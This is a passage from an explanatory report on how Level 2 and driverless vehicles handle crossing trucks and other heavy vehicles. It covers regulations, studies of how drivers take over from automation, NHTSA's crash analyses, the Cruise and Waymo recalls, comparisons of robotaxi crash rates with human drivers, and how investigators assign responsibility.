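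A proper test of the update would compare crash rates before and after it, for similar roads and distances driven on Autopilot. Later crashes alone do not show that the update failed, because no monitoring system would prevent every crash.

### Level 3 and the rules outside the United States

A Level 3 system can't rely on the driver to notice a truck, so any request for help has to come early enough for the driver to respond. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021 and applies in Europe and some other markets, covers these requests for automated lane-keeping on motorways. It originally limited speeds to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

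The car must monitor whether the driver is available to take over. If it needs the driver, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, it normally has to wait at least ten seconds before starting a controlled stop. At a constant 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in that time.

Ten seconds would be too long when a truck pulls out four seconds ahead, as at Delray Beach, so the regulation also requires the system to handle emergencies by itself, including braking for an imminent collision. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed up to its operating maximum, and the tests include one in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary obstacle. The Mach-E's cruise control, which did not respond to stationary vehicles at high speed, could not have met this requirement.

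Regulation 157 avoids most encounters with crossing trucks by allowing Level 3 systems to operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. A system approved under this rule would not have been available on either Florida highway. The rule imposes on Level 3 systems the kind of limit that Tesla said did not apply to Level 2 systems.

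UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance systems that leave the driver responsible. It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes and to escalate its warnings. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop. It must also disable the system for drivers who remain disengaged for too long or too often. Manufacturers must design the system and describe it to customers in ways that discourage overreliance. They also need an authority's approval before selling it, whereas US manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

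The Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD under this regulation in April 2026, and Popa reported that an EU-wide vote was expected in October. Prior approval should be a stronger check than waiting for crashes, but the Dutch regulator kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly it tested the driver monitoring or FSD's response to crossing trucks.

China has been preparing a mandatory national standard for Level 2 systems, which it calls combined driver assistance. The industry ministry published a draft in September 2025, with a planned starting date of January 2027. The draft would require cars to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, and to suspend the system after repeated driver disengagement. It would also test how the system itself responds to hazards, so driver monitoring alone would not be enough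 to meet the standard.

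## What studies show about drivers taking over

A driver using a Level 2 system has three tasks that are often confused: taking over when the car issues a request, noticing when the system misses a hazard without warning (a silent failure), and staying vigilant through hours in which nothing happens. A missed truck is a silent failure, and it usually comes after a long period of uneventful driving. Most of the research measures how quickly drivers respond to a request, so it probably overstates how well they would respond in crashes like those at Williston and Delray Beach, where the car gave neither driver any signal.

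### Taking over on request

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the interval between a stimulus, usually a takeover request, and the driver's first braking, steering or press of a button. The studies reported 520 average times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The range and standard deviation describe differences between groups of drivers, and individual drivers vary more.

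Many of the studies compared two conditions directly. The table gives the average difference in takeover time.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Looking at a task without holding a device | 0.29 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
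| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 s slower |
| A sound instead of a visual request alone (few studies) | 1.41 s faster |

Drivers take over far more slowly when holding a phone than when looking at a mounted screen, probably because they have to put the phone down and move their hands to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues cite separate research in which moving the arms took longer than perceiving and understanding the request to take over.

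Urgency has a large effect on takeover time because drivers with more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A long takeover time therefore doesn't always mean that the driver reacts slowly. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which takeovers without any urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

Drivers take over faster with practice, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people drove under several conditions, so many had already practised. This suggests that the overall average takeover time is too short for a driver who meets a problem for the first time. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can be hurt, and it is unclear whether this makes drivers faster or slower.

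In a newer simulator experiment with 30 drivers, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* found a similar mean of 3.12 seconds. A 2025 review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, found no agreement on a single takeover time for all situations. It calculated a mean of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably testing the cars and expecting to intervene, so ordinary owners are likely to be slower.

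### Why the slowest drivers matter most

The average response time is a poor guide to how many drivers respond too late to avoid a collision. Suppose two groups of drivers both take 2.72 seconds on average to respond, and their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, about three drivers in 10,000 take longer than five seconds. With a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, about one in 13 does, and about one in 370 takes longer than ten seconds.

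Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a higher average takeover time also tended to have a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. Holding a phone delayed takeover by an average of 1.33 seconds, but it may therefore also produce more very slow responses, so the average probably understates the harm. The studies also left out participants who never responded, which makes the averages too low. For these reasons, the researchers warn against using their results to decide how much warning is safe.

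Drivers take an average of 2.72 seconds to make a first response, and many need longer, but *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* says this figure is generally considered the minimum a driver needs to regain control safely. In the paper's own tests of two real cars, the takeover requests came only about half a second before the cars would leave their lane. The warning at Culver City came just as late, 0.49 seconds before impact, and a request that late is little better than none.

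### Why a first touch is not a safe manoeuvre

Many simulator studies count a takeover as complete once the driver has turned the steering wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way, when the car has barely begun to respond. At 69 mph, a driver who starts braking 2.72 seconds after the takeover request has already travelled 84 metres and needs another 68 to stop, so the request must come at least 4.9 seconds before the projected impact. The average delay for a handheld device raises this to 6.3 seconds.

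A fast takeover can still be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues note that drivers with little time or a high mental workload sometimes brake or steer dangerously hard. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. At Delray Beach, the truck started to cross only about four seconds before impact, so a driver with an average takeover time could not have stopped even if asked to take over at that moment.

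### The silent-failure experiments at Volvo

The most detailed evidence on silent failures comes from three test-track experiments in Sweden. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues recruited 106 Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of an XC90 that followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. The XC90 steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. The participants' job was to supervise the car, which they could override at any time by steering or braking.

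After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved around a stationary object in the lane, either an inflatable imitation car or a full rubbish bag. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed the drivers' reactions in two of the experiments. It reports that drivers could first see the object from a crest about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car ahead then hid it until about three seconds before the collision point.

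In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions, and the XC90 braked for the object by itself. Only one driver began to steer before it braked. In the other two experiments, the XC90 did not brake or give a warning, so a driver who did nothing would hit the object.

These 76 drivers had clearer instructions. The 16 in the second experiment read a two-page manual explaining the system's limits and their responsibility to supervise it. The 60 in the third had half an hour of training, including videos, which explained that the car would not detect objects in the road. All 76 received reminders if they looked away too much, and half of those in the third experiment also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

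| Preparation | Object | Hands on wheel required | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Bag | No | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Bag | No | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Imitation car | No | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Bag | Yes | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Imitation car | Yes | 5 of 15 |
| **Total** | | | **21 of 76 (28%)** |

Pipkorn and colleagues found that only one of the 76 drivers looked away from the road ahead during the last two seconds. Nine of the drivers who were required to keep their hands on the wheel still crashed, and seven of those nine had their hands on it.

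Inattention may still have contributed. Six of the 16 trained drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who avoided the object. A separate analysis cited by Pipkorn and colleagues found that 70% of all those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour.

Nine of the 30 trained drivers given a hands-on-wheel rule crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it. These groups are too small to exclude a benefit from the rule. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on the crash rate runs from a reduction of about 16 percentage points to an increase of 29.

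### Why drivers hit an object they could see

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers expected the car to act. One driver said he had not intervened "because I trusted the car". After the drive, participants rated from one to seven how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. The average was 6.2 among those who crashed and 3.8 among those who did not. All 21 crashes occurred among the 46 drivers with high trust, and none among the 26 with low trust.

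The timing of the reactions supports this explanation. Drivers with high and low trust first showed surprise at about the same time, typically 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But drivers with low trust typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and those with high trust only 1.1 seconds before. The more trusting drivers seem to have noticed the object just as early but waited longer to act.

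Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that this delay comes from how people judge an approaching object. An obstacle grows in the driver's view as the car gets closer. A driver in full control brakes or steers when it grows faster than expected. Someone who expects the car to brake will tolerate more of this growth before acting, and may realise too late that the car is not slowing down.

Trust in the car is a plausible explanation for the crashes, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. Participants rated their trust after the event, and somebody who has just driven into a rubbish bag has a reason to say they trusted the car. The experiments also had no group that drove manually, so they can't show how many drivers would have hit the object without automation. Participants knew they were in a test, with staff in the car and no other traffic nearby. Some of those who crashed said hitting the object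 would probably not have been dangerous.

In other ways, the test was easier than meeting a truck. The drivers who avoided the object all steered around it, and only six of them also braked. Swerving rarely works when a trailer blocks the whole road. At 69 mph, a driver who began to brake hard 1.9 seconds before impact would still hit the trailer at about 25 mph, and one who began 1.1 seconds before would hit it at about 49 mph.

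A truck is also much larger than anything in these experiments, which might help drivers notice it. Drivers showed surprise about two seconds earlier for the imitation car than for the bag. But they did not begin to steer significantly earlier, and in the third experiment eight of 30 drivers hit each object.

### Other evidence on silent failures

The paper by Pipkorn and colleagues reanalyzes the same drives, so it does not independently confirm the 28% crash rate. Studies by other researchers separately support parts of the explanation. In one that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, adaptive cruise control failed without warning as the car ahead braked. Its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who knew they had to slow down themselves. In another study, drivers who trusted automation more had more collisions.

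Unlike the Volvo experiments, the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* included a comparison with manual driving. It measured drivers' responses to three hazards in each mode. With the Level 2 system on, drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and came closer to a collision. When they drove manually, most slowed or steered before the hazard became urgent. Responding early would help on a road with side turnings, where a driver can slow down on seeing a truck that might pull out.

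Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel may also help. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study in which the system required this of drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road. More of them then intervened successfully when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Holding the wheel may be more useful for that kind of failure because the driver can feel the movement and needs only to steer back.

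Knowing where a system is likely to fail may help too. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise situations where the automation would predictably fail. They watched the road differently as such a failure approached, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when the failure was unpredictable.

This appears to conflict with the Volvo result, in which more than a quarter of trained drivers still crashed, possibly because DeGuzman's drivers learned to identify a failure before it happened, whereas the Volvo training described the car's limits in general and took place up to two weeks before the drive. If so, telling drivers to cover the brake at every junction may prevent more collisions with trucks than a line in the manual about cross traffic.

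### Staying alert when nothing happens

The NTSB's view that people monitor automation poorly is based on laboratory research, much of it about aviation. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people operated a flight simulator with an automatic system for detecting faults. They were worse at catching the system's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. A later meta-analysis of 18 studies, cited by Victor and colleagues, found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at noticing and recovering from failures.

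In a more sceptical work on the NTSB's list, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers can't call people complacent without first working out how often an ideal operator would check the system. Checking a reliable machine less often is sensible in many jobs, but it is riskier in a car at highway speed, because a single missed check can be fatal and the driver has only a few seconds to recover.

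In the first Volvo experiment, which gave drivers no reminders, 11 of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once in half an hour. The longest glance away lasted 39.6 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. In the second experiment, which added reminders and fuller instructions, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds.

Owners have far longer to get used to a system than participants in a 30-minute experiment. The Williston driver's car had covered about 26,000 miles on Autopilot. A four-week road trial by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 2021, comes closer to owners' experience. Drivers using a Volvo's lane centring showed more signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the trial than at the beginning.

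*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with Tesla owners who used Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. One described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and switched the system off. Another admitted not paying attention when the car was new. These accounts show that lapses happen, but a few interviews can't show how common lapses are or whether they increase with experience.

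### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, EA22-002, examined how drivers behaved in real crashes. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. It studied 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 in detail, using video, event data recorders and vehicle logs. For the other 510, which companies had reported by August 2023, it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some.

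| How NHTSA classified the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | None listed |
| Driver accidentally switched off the steering | 111 | None listed |
| Full Self-Driving Beta was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
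| Other | 37 | None listed |

The first group is the most relevant to heavy vehicles, although NHTSA does not say how many of the 211 crashes involved them. The group may also omit some heavy-vehicle crashes. NHTSA excluded 165 crashes from its main analysis because another vehicle was at fault, and these could include crashes in which a truck driver failed to yield. But the agency discusses the Warrenton collision with a turning tractor-trailer as an example of the first group, so it did not exclude every crash with a crossing truck.

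For 109 of these frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

- **10 seconds or more:** 19 crashes (17%)
- **5 to 10 seconds:** 40 crashes (37%)
- **2 to 5 seconds:** 42 crashes (39%)
- **Less than 2 seconds:** 8 crashes (7%)

In more than half of the crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. The Florida drivers needed to notice the danger just under four seconds before impact to stop in time. At similar speeds, an attentive driver could probably have avoided most of the crashes in the first two groups, if the hazard was recognisable as one from the start.

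NHTSA had data on how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver did not brake or braked less than one second before impact. In 78%, the driver did not steer or steered only in the last second. The agency found such responses in every version of Tesla's hardware. The drivers had been meeting the requirements Tesla's monitoring system set before the 2023 recall.

### Taking over by accident

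A takeover can also go wrong when the driver switches off only the automated steering, as happened in 111 crashes. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough could cancel Autosteer while cruise control stayed on. The car then kept its speed but no longer followed its lane, and the driver might not realise it. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

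Autopilot's design made this mistake easier. It resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other companies' systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centring and resumed it afterwards. One owner interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally disengaging Autopilot. Requiring drivers to prove this through steering force can therefore create a new hazard.

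### What a sample of crashes leaves out

NHTSA's figures cover only crashes, so they leave out drivers who braked in time and cannot show how often drivers fail to respond. Suppose Autopilot misses 10,000 hazards and drivers handle 9,900 of them. The other 100 become crashes, and most will show late braking or none, since that is largely why they happened. Late or no braking could therefore appear in 82% of crashes even if drivers intervened successfully 99% of the time.

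The figures also do not show that drivers do worse with Autopilot than without it. People driving unaided look at their phones, fall asleep and run into trucks too. To compare the two, NHTSA would need the same measurements from manual crashes in similar cars on similar roads, and the number of hazards that drivers encountered in each mode. The analysis is much better evidence that many of these crashes were avoidable, and that the monitoring system did not prevent them although drivers were meeting its requirements.

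Driver monitoring might make people more attentive than they are in an ordinary car, which does not remind them to look at the road. The Volvo experiments offer limited support for this. With reminders, the median share of glances away from the road that lasted more than two seconds fell from 11.3% to 7%. That was still somewhat higher than in a model of ordinary manual driving, although the experiments took place on a quiet test track and the model represents driving in real traffic. A stricter system might do better, but drivers might find it annoying.

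### Whether Level 2 systems reduce crashes

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of crash rates with the system on and off. Tesla publishes such rates, but they depend on which crashes the company learns about. NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives data only for crashes severe enough to trigger an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Some severe crashes also go unrecorded because the car has no mobile signal or the impact destroys its antenna.

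The type of road can distort the comparison even more. Suppose that cars crash once per million kilometres on freeways and three times per million on other roads, and that the system has no effect on either rate. If drivers do 90% of their assisted driving but only 30% of their manual driving on freeways, they crash 1.2 times per million kilometres with the system on and 2.4 times with it off, so the system appears to halve the risk.

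Serious crashes are also too rare for most studies to measure. Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish estimate of one crash with severe or fatal injuries for every 126 million kilometres driven by passenger cars on motorways. At that rate, a study would need about 45 billion kilometres of driving with the system, and as many without it, to have a good chance of detecting a 20% reduction. Researchers therefore tend to use insurance claims or police reports, which include many minor collisions.

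IIHS compared BMW and Nissan models that were the same or similar, which limits the effect of differences between cars, and found no added benefit from Level 2 systems. In IIHS's 2023 study, however, collision warning and emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes with trucks. The evidence for emergency braking is therefore much stronger than the evidence for adding lane centring to adaptive cruise control.

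Comparing cars with and without an automated driving system can miss a real effect, because drivers use the system for only part of their journeys. If it cut crashes by 25% while it was on, but drivers used it for a fifth of the distance they travelled, the overall reduction would be about 5%. An increase in risk would be diluted in the same way. Crashes with crossing trucks are also a small share of all crashes, so a system could make them more likely without noticeably changing the total.

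## Driverless vehicles and heavy vehicles

If the software in a driverless Level 4 car misses a truck, nobody in the car can correct it. Driverless cars have hit a bus and a towed pickup, and one collided with a fire engine, all on city streets. These crashes differ from those in Florida because, by the companies' accounts, the software generally detected the other vehicle and then misjudged where it would go.

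Most of the evidence comes from two American robotaxi companies. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, carries passengers in several US cities. Cruise, which General Motors owned, ended its driverless operations in October 2023.

### What replaces the driver

Waymo's cars combine lidar, radar and cameras, and operate only in mapped service areas, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) explains. The sensors can therefore make up for one another's weaknesses. A detailed map can also serve the same purpose as Tesla's list of harmless structures, by letting the software identify stationary radar echoes that probably come from bridges.

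Maps don't show everything. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company reviewed six events in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. These zones often contain parked or slow-moving maintenance vehicles.

Driverless fleets also have remote staff who can advise a stuck car, for example on how to get past a blocked lane, but can't act as emergency drivers. In the takeover studies, people already sitting in the car took an average of 2.72 seconds to make their first response. Even at 25 mph, a car covers 30 metres in that time. A remote worker would also have to wait for the video to arrive and work out what it showed.

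US crash reports do not make clear what remote staff did before a crash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, point out that the federal data use the same entry for driving a car remotely and for giving it remote guidance. Cruise chose that entry for its driverless cars, while Waymo entered "none", although it also uses remote assistance.

A Level 4 car must also be able to reach a safe stop by itself, and the right place to stop depends on what has just happened. Pulling out of traffic is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but not when a person is under the car. Teoh and colleagues recount that in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* records that Cruise then recalled its software because of how the cars behaved after a collision.

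An underride would make this duty harder to meet. The Delray Beach car coasted for 510 metres after the trailer sheared off its roof. A driverless car with its main lidar on the roof would lose that sensor in the same crash, and would have to recognise the collision and stop using whatever still worked.

### A bus in two hinged parts

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible hinge. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives this sequence:

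1. The bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and the software detected both sections.
2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one.
3. The bus began to slow down.
4. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it.
5. The car started braking too late to avoid the bus.

The impact speed was about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report.

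Another sensor would probably not have prevented this crash, because the car had already detected the part of the bus that it hit. The software relied too much on its estimate of another part of the bus, which the car could no longer detect.

The hinge should have helped the software correct that estimate. For a trailer hitched over the rear axle of the vehicle pulling it, the speeds of the two parts are related by:

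rear speed = front speed × cos(angle between the parts)

When the front and rear sections are in line, they move at the same speed. At an angle of 30 degrees, the rear still moves at 87% of the front's speed. An articulated bus has a slightly different hinge position, but if its rear section is stopping, its front section must be stopping too. The software had applied this connection only from front to rear.

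Such an error would have to last for some time to cause a collision. Suppose the car and the bus are both travelling at 20 mph, 10 metres apart, and the bus brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared. If the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, it could wait about 2.6 seconds before braking and still avoid the bus. Cruise did not publish the actual speeds and distances, but this example suggests that the car may have given more weight to the false prediction than to the shrinking gap for a couple of seconds.

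Cruise had introduced the faulty software on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. It updated its cars two days after the collision and then filed a recall covering 300 driving systems. The company determined that the problem would not recur, though the filing includes no test results. The fault also matters for tractor-trailers, since a trailer can hide its tractor from a car behind in the same way.

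### A pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards while driving straight along a central turning lane. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where the first Waymo car approached from behind and struck it with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and a second Waymo car then hit the pickup too. Both collisions were at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

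Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the problem to an incorrect prediction of the towed pickup's motion. This implies that the software had detected the pickup, but the report doesn't explicitly confirm that or describe the predicted path.

The software may have treated this pickup as an ordinary trailer, which swings into line behind a tow truck that is driving straight. If such a trailer starts at an angle of 20 degrees and its axle is 3.6 metres behind the hitch, the angle falls to about 1 degree within 11 metres. But the pickup's wheels that were still on the road were steered to one side. If they were turned by 20 degrees, the pickup would settle at an angle of 20 degrees, and software that treated it as a trailer would keep predicting that it was about to move out of the way.

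Waymo is probably right that such an encounter is "exceptionally rare", but this is less reassuring than it sounds. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat the same error when they meet the same unusual vehicle, as the second Waymo car did with the badly towed truck. Human drivers' errors are more independent, so after one driver hits such a truck, the next may still notice it.

Because the vehicles shared the same software, Waymo could distribute the remedy quickly. It updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January. It filed the recall in February 2024, after discussing the collisions with NHTSA five times.

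### A fire engine in the oncoming lane

A fire engine struck the side of a driverless Cruise car at the junction of Turk and Polk streets in San Francisco shortly after 10 pm on 17 August 2023, injuring the car's passenger. This crash is the most like those in Florida, in that a heavy vehicle was crossing the car's path. Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023) reports that the engine had its lights and siren on. A firefighter at the scene said the car did not yield, according to CBS News.

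Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023), a preliminary account published the day after the collision, reports that the company's car detected the siren as soon as it was distinguishable from background noise and identified the fire engine almost immediately when it came into view. But the fire engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get round a red light, which made its path harder for the car's software to predict. The car detected the risk of a collision and braked, but too late to prevent it.

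This account is compatible with the firefighter's, since a car that starts braking at the last moment has not really yielded. Buildings hid the engine until it was close to the junction, so the car may have had little time to stop even if it identified the engine "almost immediately". Cruise gave no distances or times. It also reported more than 168,000 encounters with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023, but that figure is little evidence of safety without a count of the encounters that required the car to give way.

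Cruise later updated its software to recognise sirens better and to slow down when it detects one, according to InsideEVs. This is sensible because a siren can be heard around a corner. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop from 25 mph, but less than 4 metres from 10 mph. Slowing down early would help even when the software couldn't predict which lane the engine would use.

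Cruise halved its fleet after this collision and another crash, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Three recalls or software updates aren't enough to tell whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. The best independent comparison is the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, published as a preprint in July 2026. It covers about 50 million driverless miles travelled by Waymo's cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The comparison group is all non-freeway human driving in the same urban areas and years, about 222 billion miles.

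Companies have had to report very minor contacts that most drivers would never mention to the police. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They included doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's rate. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
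| Side-impact and angle crashes | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

The overall difference is too large to be chance, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 75% lower. The rear-end figure is less precise because it is based on only two Waymo crashes. Waymo supplied the mileage figures, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not volunteer theirs. The result therefore can't be extended to Tesla, Zoox or Chinese robotaxis.

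Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt, which partly explains the injury figure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* estimates that occupancy explains about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between crashes of driverless and human-driven vehicles.

Another objection is that the human figures include old cars without modern safety features. Swiss Re and Waymo addressed this in an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), injury claims against Waymo were 92% less frequent than against drivers overall and 90% less frequent than against drivers of the newest cars. But these were liability claims, so they largely measure crashes for which someone held the insured vehicle responsible.

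### Crashes at intersections

Waymo reports an even larger reduction in injury crashes at intersections than IIHS found for side-impact and angle crashes. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 15 of these intersection crashes over that distance, 96% fewer than the 404 expected of human drivers. It reported the same percentage in a peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million miles.

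Waymo's benchmark adjusts for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without this adjustment, the expected number would be about 275, and Waymo's 15 crashes would still be 95% fewer. Empty cars don't seem to explain the result either, because intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 95% less common.

The gap between Waymo's 96% and IIHS's 61% probably comes mostly from what each study counts. IIHS included crashes that only damaged the vehicles and sorted crashes by the angle of impact. Waymo's main comparison counts crashes with injuries and adjusts for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Both results favour Waymo, but 61% is the more cautious estimate for crashes of all severities.

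In collisions with crossing trucks, it also matters which vehicle hit the other. The Level 4 companies that IIHS studied had 45 police-reportable side-impact and angle crashes in total, including those with a supervising driver in the car. The automated car struck the other vehicle in only ten of them, so crashes like the two in Florida, where the car drove into the side of another vehicle, were the less common kind.

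*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human-driven vehicles, which provides some evidence on companies that do not publish their mileage. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, as at Williston, made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless vehicles as for human-driven ones. In crashes between vehicles on straight crossing paths, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact 20% of the time, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles. This fits a pattern in which the automated vehicle stops for a conflict and is then hit.

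The study has weaknesses. A language model classified the crashes from the companies' written accounts, and about four-fifths of the driverless crashes were Waymo's. A smaller share of turning crashes also does not necessarily mean a lower rate. Robotaxis might have fewer turning crashes partly because their routes avoid difficult left turns.

### From city streets to rural highways

These results are much weaker evidence about roads like those at Williston and Delray Beach, which had speed limits of 65 and 55 mph. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, and none happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where about a fifth of the human crashes occurred. Waymo's mileage is not broken down by speed limit, so it is unclear whether its cars avoided crashes on the faster roads or hardly drove on them.

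Under hard braking, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph, 29 metres from 45 mph and 68 metres from the Delray Beach car's speed. A system could handle city junctions very well and still recognise a trailer too late on a rural highway. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, but trucks rarely cross there, so even good freeway results would be little evidence of how a system handles crossing trucks.

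The study period is also too short to compare deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Level 4 crashes, but at the human rate in their data, drivers covering Waymo's 50 million miles would have been involved in only about 1.1 fatal crashes. A fleet with that same rate would have a roughly one-in-three chance of having none over that distance. Waymo's newer figures show 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, which is stronger evidence on severe crashes, but they also come from city streets.

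A driverless car could in principle have stopped at Delray Beach, but it would have had only about 1.2 seconds to react, even if it had predicted the truck's path well. It would have needed to detect a dark trailer reliably from about 100 metres away. None of these crash-rate studies tests that ability or gives a separate rate for collisions with trucks, buses or fire engines.

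## How the crashes are investigated and responsibility is assigned

In the United States, up to four bodies can examine the same crash. Police investigate whether anyone broke a traffic law, the NTSB studies what caused the crash and how to prevent another, NHTSA checks whether the vehicle has a safety defect, and a civil court decides who must pay for the harm. Their findings on the Williston crash seem contradictory at first.

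| Body | What it can do | Result for Williston |
|---|---|---|
| Florida Highway Patrol | Issue a citation or support criminal charges | Cited the truck driver for failing to yield |
| NTSB | Recommend changes, but not order them | Blamed both drivers and found that Autopilot's design contributed |
| NHTSA | Require a recall | Closed its case without identifying a defect |
| Civil court | Award damages | No damages ruling appears to have followed |

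### Three findings on one crash

In December 2016, the highway patrol cited the truck driver for a noncriminal traffic violation. The driver had a duty to yield whether a person or a computer was steering the approaching car, so the police did not need to assess Autopilot.

The NTSB can name several causes without deciding how much each contributed. Federal regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties". The NTSB could therefore cite the design of Tesla's Autopilot as a cause without showing that the design broke a rule or was worse than other carmakers' designs.

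NHTSA considered a narrower question because, apart from breaches of its safety standards, it can require a recall only for a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Its investigation covered 43,781 Teslas, and the agency found their emergency braking in line with the state of the art. A limit shared by the whole industry is hard to classify as a defect in one company's cars, even if it contributes to deaths.

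NHTSA cited a 1975 court ruling that a risk from foreseeable misuse by owners can count as a defect. It considered distractions longer than seven seconds, like the one it inferred in the Williston crash, uncommon but foreseeable. It then ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse the company had anticipated. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep. NHTSA judged that the company's safeguards appeared to address the unreasonable risk.

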